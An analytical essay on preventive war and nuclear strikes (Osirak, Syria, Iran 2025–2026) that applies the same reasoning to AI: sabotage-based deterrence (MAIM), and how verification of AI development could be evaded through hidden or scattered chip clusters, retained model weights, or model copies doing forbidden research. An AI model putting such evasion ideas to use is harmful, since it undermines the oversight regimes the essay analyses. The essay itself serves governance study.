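War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows this with two states that dispute a territory worth 1. If state A would win a war with probability p, and fighting destroys a share d of the territory's value, A can expect p(1 − d) from a war. State B can offer A that much and keep the rest, including the part that fighting would have destroyed. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, A expects 0.48 from a war and B expects 0.32. If B concedes 0.48 to A, it keeps 0.52.

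This works because B can hand over the territory at once. If the balance of power is about to change, B has to make some of its concessions later, when it may no longer want to.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute a territory that yields 1 in each of two decades. A war now would settle who owns it for both decades and destroy a tenth of the yield. The stronger state would win today with probability 0.8, but its rival is building a bomb, and in the second decade the probability will be only 0.2. Attacking now is worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44. If the stronger state waits, its rival will concede no more in the second decade than the state could win by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Even if the rival conceded the whole yield in the first decade, waiting would be worth only 1.18, so the stronger state attacks.

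Both states would do better with a split of 1.5 to 0.5 than with war, from which the rival expects only 0.36. But the rival would have to concede 0.5 in the second decade, when nothing could make it concede more than 0.18. In Powell's words, after a large and rapid enough shift "the once-weak bargainer is certain to want to renege". Peace is possible if the shift is smaller. If the stronger state's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, waiting could be worth as much as 1.54 to it, which is more than it expects from war.

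Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may prefer to fight if the long-run cost of the forces that deter its rival is higher than the expected cost of eliminating the threat. This also applies when the rival is a latent state, since watching and containing one has no obvious end date.

### Attacking on suspicion

A state chooses whether to build a bomb, so it can avoid Powell's problem by not building one. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces a 2014 paper on this point by two Yale political scientists, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. Economic growth rarely shifts power quickly enough to cause a preventive war, and most large, rapid shifts come from military investment. If rivals could see that investment perfectly, they would attack any state that began it, and knowing this, no state would begin. Monteiro's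 *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarizes the paper as finding that "peace always prevails" under these conditions.

War therefore requires uncertainty about whether a state is building a bomb. A state that might be able to hide its programme is tempted to finish a bomb before others find out, and other states, knowing this, may attack on ambiguous evidence. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq no longer had a nuclear weapons programme.

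A toy example shows how suspicion enters the decision. Let s be the chance that a strike would stop the programme, b the chance that the target will break out if nobody attacks, L the attacker's loss if it does, and c the cost of striking. If a failed strike changes nothing, the strike pays when

s × b × L > c

With s = 0.5, L = 0.6 and c = 0.1, b must exceed 0.1/0.3, or one third, so the attacker can have reason to strike without thinking a breakout is likely. The table changes one assumption at a time.

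| Assumption changed | Breakout chance above which a strike pays |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Success chance 0.8 | 21% |
| Success chance 0.2 | 83% |
| Cost 0.2 | 67% |
| A failed strike makes the target 80% likely to build a bomb | 57% |
| A successful strike only delays the bomb and saves a tenth of the loss | Never |

The more effective a preventive strike is, the less likely breakout has to be for an attacker to launch it. An attacker confident in its strike will sometimes act when the odds are almost four to one that the target was not going to break out. Debs and Monteiro reach the same result, finding that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more often they hit states that are not arming.

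The last two rows depend on what happens after the strike. If the target reacts by rushing for a bomb, the probability of breakout needed to justify a strike rises to 57 per cent. If the strike only delays the target, it is not worth making in this example, even against a state that is certain to break out, unless the attacker can use the delay for something such as a deal or a change of government.

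In a 2016 paper, Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe studied how an outsider's decision whether to strike a nuclear programme changes as it monitors the programme through imperfect intelligence. Early on, the outsider can wait, because the bomb is far away and programmes often stall. The case for striking grows as the programme seems to get closer to success, which is also when a mistaken estimate does the most harm.

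The target can also make itself harder to hit in the meantime. Suppose b rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.7 over three years, while the target digs tunnels that lower s from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.2. The expected benefit of a strike, s × b × L, is 0.084, then 0.12, then 0.084, so it exceeds the cost of 0.1 only in the middle year. A hedger that understood this would want to get through that year quickly, or to let in inspectors whose findings lowered b.

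### Raids before 2025

Governments have rarely attacked nuclear programmes. In a 2010 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked, or considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. The attacks targeted the programmes of four countries: Germany, Japan, Iraq and Iran. Most took place during a wider war. Allied raiders hit the Norwegian heavy-water plant that supplied Germany's reactor research, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, and an American-led coalition bombed Iraq's programme in 1991.

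Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country if they had fought it violently before, if it had a highly autocratic regime, or if its foreign policy interests were far from their own. These conditions plausibly raise L in the toy example, the loss a government expects from the other side's bomb. Because there have been so few attacks, the statistics are more useful for identifying which governments feel threatened than for predicting the next attack.

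Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 is the best-known example of a strike that was not part of a war between the two countries. Eight F-16s destroyed the French-built research reactor near Baghdad before it started up. Iranian aircraft had attacked it the previous September but did little damage. The raid ended Iraq's most visible route to plutonium, and France never rebuilt the reactor.

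But Iraq then secretly pursued highly enriched uranium. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, that Iraq's programme had been drifting, and that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to fund a serious covert one. The CIA underestimated that programme's progress before the 1991 war. Defenders of the raid reply that an Iraq with both the reactor and the covert programme might have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait. On either account, outsiders knew less about Iraq's nuclear work after the raid than before it.

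Israel's 2007 strike, which destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria, was more successful. Syria had built the reactor secretly with North Korean help and did not rebuild it. The reactor was a single building that had not yet produced plutonium, and Syria depended on foreigners for the knowledge to make another. These are about the best conditions for a strike, and they no longer hold once a state can make its own centrifuges.

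### Iran from 2018 to 2026

Iran had that ability and, by 2025, a large stock of enriched uranium. The 2015 deal had kept it about a year from having enough material for a bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year and was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021. According to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, by late 2024 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a weapon in two weeks or less, but building a warhead and fitting it to a missile would probably have taken several months to more than a year.

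On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but could not, because Israel began bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

The United States soon joined in, and in twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. They argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a weapon. Murphy reports that the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. These positions are compatible, because a government that follows the toy example needs only a high enough b to strike. Two weeks also leave it almost no time to wait for better evidence.

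Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. It agreed with the IAEA on a process for resuming safeguards there, but cancelled the agreement when the agency's board passed a resolution criticising Iran in November 2025 (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). On 28 February 2026, during talks about the nuclear programme, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American officials gave several reasons for this war, including regime change, so it is a less clear case of prevention than the 2025 campaign. By November the Pentagon put the war's cost to the United States at $48.3 billion.

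A memorandum in June 2026 briefly looked like a way out. Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. A week later, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026), the head of the IAEA indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal. On 8 July, after new clashes in the Strait of Hormuz, President Trump called the memorandum "over".

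In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), 23 of the 35 members voted for the resolution, eight abstained, and China, Russia and Niger voted against it. China and Russia can veto any sanctions. Iran's ambassador said that the air strikes had made safe access for inspectors "materially impossible". A deputy foreign minister complained that Iran's opponents had attacked inspected sites, disrupted verification and then used the disruption as a pretext for the resolution.

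By mid-November, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, was saying that no negotiations were under way and that not a particle of enriched material would leave the country (Reuters, *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country*, 2026). The IAEA told its members that it did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

### What the strikes bought

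The 2025 strikes removed most of Iran's known ability to enrich uranium, and no Iranian bomb has appeared in the eighteen months since. We would expect this if the strikes worked or if Iran had no plan to build a bomb in 2025, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

The weak point of the result is the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that the IAEA said in June 2026 that it had no information about the stock and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities". If the material survived, a hidden workshop could in theory turn part of it into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium within a year. Before the bombing, analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time from figures that inspectors had checked. Now it could be anywhere from a few weeks, if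 Isfahan holds a working plant and the uranium, to several years.

In terms of the toy example, the strikes reduced Iran's capacity but left everyone less sure of b. Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that this uncertainty is dangerous because it makes further attacks more attractive. A government that cannot rule out a hidden plant may strike again on weaker evidence than it had the first time.

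The events also show that the stronger side has a commitment problem. If Iran gave up its uranium, it would lose its main bargaining asset, and the United States could then demand more or attack anyway. Washington had left the 2015 deal while Iran was complying and had gone to war in the middle of talks, so Tehran had little reason to trust an American promise to hold back. Rezaei's refusal to give up the uranium therefore makes sense whether or not Iran wants a bomb.

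### What a hedger might conclude

*Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, describes growing calls to reconsider Iran's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. It attributes these calls to a loss of confidence in safeguards after the attacks. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports the same discussion in parliament. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent.

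These statements are also threats, so they are poor evidence of what Iran will do. Xinhua's *Iran could pull out of NPT, change nuclear doctrine if U.S. attacks* (2026) quotes Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman of parliament's national security committee, who said in July that leaving the treaty would be an option if the United States attacked again. American forces struck more than eighty targets in Iran that week and destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in September. In mid-November parliament was still debating the matter. When a government repeats a threat to build after each attack without carrying it out, the threat loses value and also raises b in its opponents' calculations.

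Other governments could draw several incompatible lessons from Iran. One is that having near-weapons-grade uranium without a weapon is the worst position, because it gives enemies a reason to attack and little to deter them. A state could respond by staying well below that level, as Japan does with a powerful ally behind it, or by going straight to a bomb in secret, as North Korea's survival might suggest. A state that wants to keep the option of building a bomb could also bury its plants, spread them out and tell inspectors less, since the plants bombed in Iran were ones it had declared. This last lesson would do the most damage to any future agreement.

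Iran's case supports the second lesson less strongly than it appears to. Secret work is also risky, because discovery would raise b sharply. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor without waiting for the IAEA to inspect it. The historical record fits the view that strikes are most effective against early, concentrated programmes, and that once a programme is frightening enough to attack, a strike mostly delays it.

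### Sabotage as a way to deter

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes applying the threat of preventive attack to AI, an approach it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

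Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments have reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that controlled it might invent weapons that cancel out everyone else's nuclear deterrent, and a rival that lost control of it would put everybody in danger. They think other governments can stop such a project before it succeeds, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. A government that knows this should expect its own bid for dominance to fail, and so should not make one.

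They arrange the means of sabotage on a ladder that runs from the quietest to the most violent:

- **Espionage:** agencies read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
- **Covert sabotage:** insiders or hackers tamper with weights or training data, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
- **Overt cyberattack:** attackers openly disable a data centre's cooling or power.
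- **Physical attack:** missiles or bombs hit data centres or power plants.
- **Wider hostilities:** the attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so an attacker on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder may go unnoticed. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars, yet remain vulnerable to insiders and hackers. They advise governments not to fortify their data centres, by analogy with the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also want governments to tell each other what would provoke each step on the ladder, put large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that can distinguish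 a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

Sabotage could be a more credible punishment for cheating than the one in Gan's game, where the other side resumes racing. If racing is very dangerous, nobody will believe that threat. Sabotage reduces the danger, so a government has more reason to carry it out. Suppose that sabotage has an even chance of restoring the pause, which has a payoff of 2.5 in Gan's game, and otherwise leads to a race, which has a payoff of 1.0. Its average payoff is 1.75, so a government would choose it over immediate racing unless carrying it out lowered that payoff by more than 0.75.

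However, under the same payoffs, a cheater never does worse than it would by complying, unless sabotage also imposes a penalty. If the other side disables its project, the cheater goes back to the pause and gets 2.5, the same as for complying. If it escapes detection, it gets 3.2. When the chance of escaping is even, the penalty has to be worth at least 0.7 to deter cheating. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (who had earlier proposed virtual nuclear arsenals) made this objection without payoff figures for the research organisation RAND. They argued that stopping your own programme leaves you about as badly off as having someone else stop it, so the threat of sabotage may not persuade anyone to stop.

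Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on defence, which would slow it down, and that a racer that hardened its sites while refusing to talk would confirm its intentions. Losing data centres would also be a penalty, since a frontier site costs billions of dollars. But this answer relies on the more violent steps of the ladder. If quiet sabotage only spoils a training run, the cheater loses some months of computing and can try again.

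### Where is the line, and who can see it?

An attacker has to know what it is trying to stop, and critics object that MAIM has no clear threshold. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one country could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are only months apart. David Abecassis argued that the obvious trigger, AI research that runs without people, might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond.

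Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line, and that most projections put months to years between crossing it and reaching superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

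The comparison with the power grid is less reassuring than it may seem, because a company automating its research is harder to spot than a blackout. Companies automate gradually and for commercial reasons. Even a government that noticed its rival halfway along Gan's full-speed path would have only about three months to gather intelligence, agree on a response and carry out sabotage.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that chips and data centres are visible, but algorithms, model designs and training data also matter and are much harder to monitor. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed far less infrastructure than they expected. Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence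 and sabotage it, or might miss a new model design altogether. Spying is itself provocative, because an agent who monitors a rival's laboratory can also steal its secrets.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say the race causes this problem, not their proposal. They argue that the proposal would reduce the problem through inspections and agreed signals. They are partly right, since governments would spy and prepare cyberattacks even if no one had named the practice.

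The reply overlooks that governments would use sabotage more often if it were easier. MAIM's supporters want better cyberattacks so that nobody has to resort to missiles. In the toy example, cutting the cost of a strike from 0.1 to 0.02 lowers the chance of breakout needed to justify a strike from 33 per cent to about 7. A government with easy, deniable sabotage would interfere with many projects that posed no threat, and its rival would come to treat ordinary failures as attacks.

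Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case also fits AI poorly. It depends on a state being able to see that an investment would provoke an attack and choose not to make it. Much of the growth in AI capacity comes from companies serving customers, so in this respect it is closer to the economic growth that Debs and Monteiro set aside as rare. A government could reveal every chip in the country and still alarm its rival, because the commercial build-up would continue.

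### Many buildings, and files that copy

Destroying three plants was enough to stop Iran's declared enrichment, but AI capacity is spread much more widely. Two Chinese sites may match Huawei's Horinger campus in capacity. If they do, destroying all three would remove about 240,000 H100-equivalents, or 6 to 12 per cent of China's estimated stock. Destroying Colossus 2 would remove less than 4 per cent of American capacity.

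Striking the building where a model is being trained would delay the run by days or weeks, because developers save copies of a partly trained model as they go and could resume from the latest copy at another site after rearranging their machines. The chip supply chain is a better target for a long delay. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block access to the best hardware for months or years. But disrupting the supply chain would also hurt the attacker's own industry, and it would not affect chips already installed.

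Finished models are harder still to destroy because their weights are so easy to copy and hide. A strike therefore has to come before training ends, when evidence about what the model will do is weakest. Theft removes much of a rival's lead without destroying anything, an alternative to bombing that has no nuclear equivalent. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting rivals' models.

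Data centres are still easy to damage. Early in the 2026 war, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that another strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. The strikes show that cheap weapons can reach data centres and that a host country may suffer damage in a war it did not start. They don't show whether anyone would bomb a data centre to stop a training run, because these sites served ordinary cloud customers and were damaged as part of a general campaign against the Gulf states.

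### When the target has nuclear weapons

Every country whose nuclear programme was attacked in Fuhrmann and Kreps's record lacked nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s, decided against it, and tolerated the Chinese bomb after 1964. A rival that wanted to stop frontier AI today would have to attack the United States or China, and both can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

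The toy example can include this by adding the chance of nuclear war to the loss from striking. Such a war counts as a loss of 1, and the other numbers stay the same.

| Chance that the strike leads to nuclear war | Breakout chance above which a strike pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 100% |

A strike with a one in five chance of leading to nuclear war would never be worth making. Supporters of MAIM would say that the loss from a rival's superintelligence should also be set near 1, since it might end the attacker's independence or kill everyone. With a loss of 1, a strike with a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war needs a breakout chance of only 40 per cent to be worth making. The conclusion depends almost entirely on how bad a government thinks the rival's success would be, and there is less evidence for that than for any other quantity here.

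Nuclear weapons therefore push a would-be saboteur towards the lower steps of the ladder, where it can act without anyone being sure who did it. This probably makes open attacks on American or Chinese data centres unlikely for now, and it makes threats most believable when the threatened attack would do the least lasting damage.

States without nuclear weapons get no such protection. A middle power with one large national cluster and a government its neighbours distrust would be much more like Iraq in 1981. Host countries such as the UAE are exposed differently, because an attacker could hit an American company's chips on Emirati soil and hope Washington would not treat it as an attack on the United States.

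## Setting limits that leave time to respond

An agreement protects its members only if they can detect a breakout, decide on a response and carry it out before the breakout succeeds. Drafters can slow the breakout or help the other members detect it and respond faster.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report applied this rule to atomic energy in 1946. It called for danger signals early enough for other nations to act, alone or together. It expressed doubt that inspectors could provide them while governments ran their own plants, because the inspectors would have to guess what each owner intended. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own every dangerous operation, from uranium mining to enrichment. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, whatever its purpose, and a government that seized an international plant would reveal its intentions. The United States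 took a modified version to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The NPT later left the plants in national hands and relied on inspection.

Proposals for AI mostly follow the NPT. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. MIRI calls catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods in its *Summary* of the draft, but the draft lets companies keep their data centres and chips under monitoring. The same data centre could serve permitted customers one day and run forbidden training the next, without any seizure that would alert others.

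### How much time to aim for

The 2015 Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of one year. The proposal that circulated before the planned September 2026 summit aims for a gap of two to three years between the best permitted model and a dangerous one. It defines a dangerous model as one that can improve itself without people or help someone carry out a biological attack. The proposal aims for a true gap of at least a year and assumes that estimates will be badly wrong. If the estimated gap were three years and the estimate were three times too long, a tolerable one year would remain. The same error in a one-year estimate would leave four months, which is too little.

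Nuclear history suggests that deciding to act is the slowest part of a response. Levite and Dalton find that governments facing a state near the threshold tend to put off the decision because they hope for better information or want to avoid a failure on their watch. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly drew a red line at 20 per cent enrichment. Iran was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021, and inspectors reported it, but Israel did not attack until 2025. Levite and Dalton think Israel acted only after it had apparently concluded that Iran was going beyond the threshold. Governments may also take longer because they believe they have longer, so these four years don't show how fast they could decide, but they do make a target of two to three years look modest.

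MIRI's draft sets short deadlines on paper. A government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, and a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of an inspection order. But the order needs the consent of every member of an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. To check on each other, they would depend on spies, satellites and whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum. A member that found credible evidence could then turn to sanctions, cyberattack or, as a last resort, military force, and the council would review the action afterwards. Enforcement between the two countries that matter most therefore comes down to sabotage and strikes, the same threats that make latent states nervous.

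MIRI's drafters mention but leave out a measure that would speed up the decision to respond. Chips could be made to stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. If a country broke out, the others would only have to stop renewing, so their habit of delay would help the agreement. But a rival could also switch off the machines that serve a country's banks and hospitals. The hardware isn't ready either, and the drafters rely on an estimate that developing secure controls of this kind would take two to five years.

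### What each tool does

| Tool | Effect on the time available | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Others notice a diversion sooner | Inspectors may see private and military work | Small or smuggled clusters stay hidden |
| Capping chips | A breakout takes longer | Less computing for customers | Better algorithms make fewer chips enough |
| Capping training runs | A breach is easier to define | Developers give up better models | An open violator ignores the cap |
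| Restricting research | Chip limits stay useful for longer | Censorship and lost discoveries | Small teams or AI agents work unseen |
| Deleting the best models | A breakout starts further back | Users lose those models | Someone keeps a copy |
| Controlling suppliers | Stocks grow more slowly | Exporters lose sales | Installed chips keep running |
| Assuring access | Fewer states build their own capacity | Suppliers take on lasting obligations | Customers do not trust the promise |

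A cap on training runs does the least to slow a breakout, though negotiators usually discuss it first. Like the Iran deal's ceiling on enrichment, it needs other limits beside it, because a government that decides to break the cap can use every chip it has. The cap still matters in peacetime because it keeps companies from advancing the point from which a breakout would start.

### Sixteen chips

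MIRI's draft allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 35 per cent utilisation they perform

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

and would need 1.8 × 10⁸ seconds, or 5.7 years, to reach the draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's own figure is two years, because it assumes 50 per cent utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast. Either figure leaves time to find the chips.

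The draft also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them are free to download. The same 16 chips would reach this lower limit in seven months, which leaves much less time to respond.

The draft gives governments 120 days to declare every cluster above the 16-chip line. Its plan for finding these clusters is more cautious and starts with the largest. The table compares that plan with what a hidden cluster could do if it started work the day the agreement took effect.

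| Hidden cluster | New model, 10²⁴ FLOP | Retraining an old model, 10²³ FLOP | Authorities expect to find it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3.3 days | 8 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | 33 days | 3.3 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100s | 11 months | 33 days | Day 100 |
| About 16 H100s | 5.7 years | 7 months | Year 2 |

At every size, the authorities would find the cluster before it finished training a forbidden new model, but too late to stop it from retraining an old one. The drafters partly anticipate this by asking governments to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100s before the agreement begins.

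The drafters expect sites with 10,000 chips or more to be fairly easy to find from their size and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their methods include checking sales records, interviewing cooling engineers, and visiting aluminium smelters, which use as much electricity as a large data centre and could hide one.

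A cheater might spread its chips out. A hundred sets of 16 chips would cost about $50 million and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three weeks if they worked together efficiently over ordinary connections. The draft counts chips networked for one job as a single cluster and bans research into methods that would make training on scattered chips practical.

A high registration rate can also be misleading. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for managing AI until 2040, would put 98.5 per cent of chips in audited sites, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The other 1.5 per cent would be 660,000 H100-equivalents, out of the 44 million in the world in mid-2026. A single project that controlled them all could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven weeks. In practice they would be scattered among many owners, but MIRI is right that the number of untracked chips matters more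 than the percentage.

### Why chip limits need research limits

If the computing needed for a given model falls threefold a year, the minimum size of the clusters that inspectors must watch falls at the same rate. After three years, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to drop below one.

The 5.7-year margin shrinks in the same way. Suppose the owner of 16 hidden chips wants a model as good as today's methods could produce with 10²⁴ FLOP. Training that starts immediately takes 5.7 years. If the owner first waits 20 months for other people's improvements, training takes only 11 months, and the project finishes in 31 months. A single discovery could also remove most of the margin. MIRI's drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. An advance of that size would reduce 5.7 years to less than ten months.

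MIRI would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Medical and other specialised research could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, check where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI thinks this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of whom are essential.

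One precedent is the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about making nuclear weapons secret in the United States from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. It is still unsettled whether the Constitution allows this, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before it reached the Supreme Court. A gentler precedent is an international centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

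Tracking researchers is less useful when models do the research. The 2025 draft relies on the judgement that running existing models would not speed up AI research very much. A year later, the September proposal expected GPT-6, an OpenAI model, to speed it up drastically. MIRI concedes that checking whether someone is training a model is much easier than checking what an existing model is doing. A government could have thousands of copies of a permitted model do the forbidden work while its registered researchers passed every interview.

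Plan A relies on openness more than prohibition. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast* describes a plan in which companies would make their research transparent, many countries would catch up near the frontier, and no state could safely use a large cluster for a sudden bid for superintelligence. The LessWrong post *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* gives two arguments for openness. National regulators who can see each other's rules and the research can agree on finer limits than a cap on computing. Companies also have less reason to push ahead if competitors can quickly copy what they find.

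Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A* dispute how much this would slow the development of better algorithms, and one thinks the plan largely discounts the chance that a small laboratory finds a new method needing little compute. Openness also leaves less time to respond. If everyone knows the best methods, a cheater starts level with its rivals, and in that case Gan's pause lasts only if a cheater needs a large lead.

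Plan A allows one to two years to develop ways of checking compliance without relying on trust, and assumes that computing nobody can track will become feasible in about ten years. That leaves eight or nine years in which the full system could work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, presents the plan as a proposal rather than a prediction in an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

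### Deleting the best models

The September proposal would also move the starting point back. It estimates that, at current rates, AI research without people is only one to two years away, which is already closer than the target of two to three years. It tentatively suggests that developers destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

Deleting private models can't gain much time by itself, because the best published models trail them by only six to eight months, in the author's estimate, and can't be recalled. Adding those months to the one to two years gives 18 to 32 months. Tighter chip limits would have to provide the rest. The author treats model strength and chips as interchangeable up to a point, so a strong model with a small chip allowance might give the same breakout time as a weaker model with twice the chips.

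Nobody could verify the deletion either. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could check for missing uranium by comparing its stock with the records of its enrichment plant, but copying a file leaves no such gap. A government that kept a secret copy would start its breakout ahead of the members that had deleted theirs, so deletion could leave honest members worse off than a freeze at the current level.

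### Suppliers and customers

MIRI's draft agreement would normally let members buy chips from each other, with tracking, but selling chip-making equipment would require unanimous approval from the Executive Council. The equipment rule is stricter because a chip lasts a few years, while a factory can supply many generations of chips. The concern is that a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment.

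Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party to a treaty. In the nuclear case, Taiwan is outside the NPT but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the United States. The drafters suggest something similar for Taiwan's chip factories.

Supplier controls work slowly because they don't affect chips already installed. They would lengthen a breakout that began next year more than one that began this month. They also encourage the countries they target to build their own chip industries, as China is doing with Huawei.

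Other countries also need a reason to join. When MIRI's team announced *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it proposed access to permitted AI systems as the natural incentive, backed by sanctions and visa bans. This resembles the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology to members that forgo nuclear weapons.

A promise of supply has to hold even during a dispute with the supplier. Iran owned a stake in the French enrichment plant Eurodif but never received any uranium from it. In 2019 the IAEA opened a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails. An AI equivalent would be harder to design because more dependable access tends to create more latency. Using a model over the internet gives a country little latent capacity, but the supplier can cut off access almost immediately. If the country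 has the weights and enough chips to run them, the supplier can't cut it off, but the country then has much of what it would need to break out.

A neutral host might avoid part of this problem by running models for countries that agree not to build large clusters. MIRI's staged plan includes pooled resources of this kind, though it gives no details. The host would need a government that neither the United States nor China could easily pressure. It would also need so many chips that it could become a breakout risk itself.

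### More openness from those with more capacity

Levite and Dalton think banning threshold status would be politically, legally and technically infeasible. They propose instead that a state's duty to be transparent should grow with its nuclear activity. A state that enriches uranium should be able to show a commercial need for it. Enriching above 20 per cent or separating plutonium would bring special reporting rules and stockpile limits. States that did neither would face lighter checks and get easier access to nuclear technology. The rules would apply to every country, so accepting them would not be an admission of guilt.

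Levite and Dalton expect non-nuclear states to resist new burdens because these states see little progress on disarmament while the nuclear powers expand their arsenals.

The principle transfers quite well to AI and may be politically easier to apply. Inspections under the NPT are mostly of countries without nuclear weapons, whereas most inspections under a chip agreement would take place in the United States and China, because most of the chips are there. MIRI's draft already scales the burden of monitoring, from none for 16 chips to the closest checks for sites that once trained frontier models. The test of commercial need is less useful for AI, since operators of almost any large cluster can find customers, but a drafter could still require an explanation for idle capacity.

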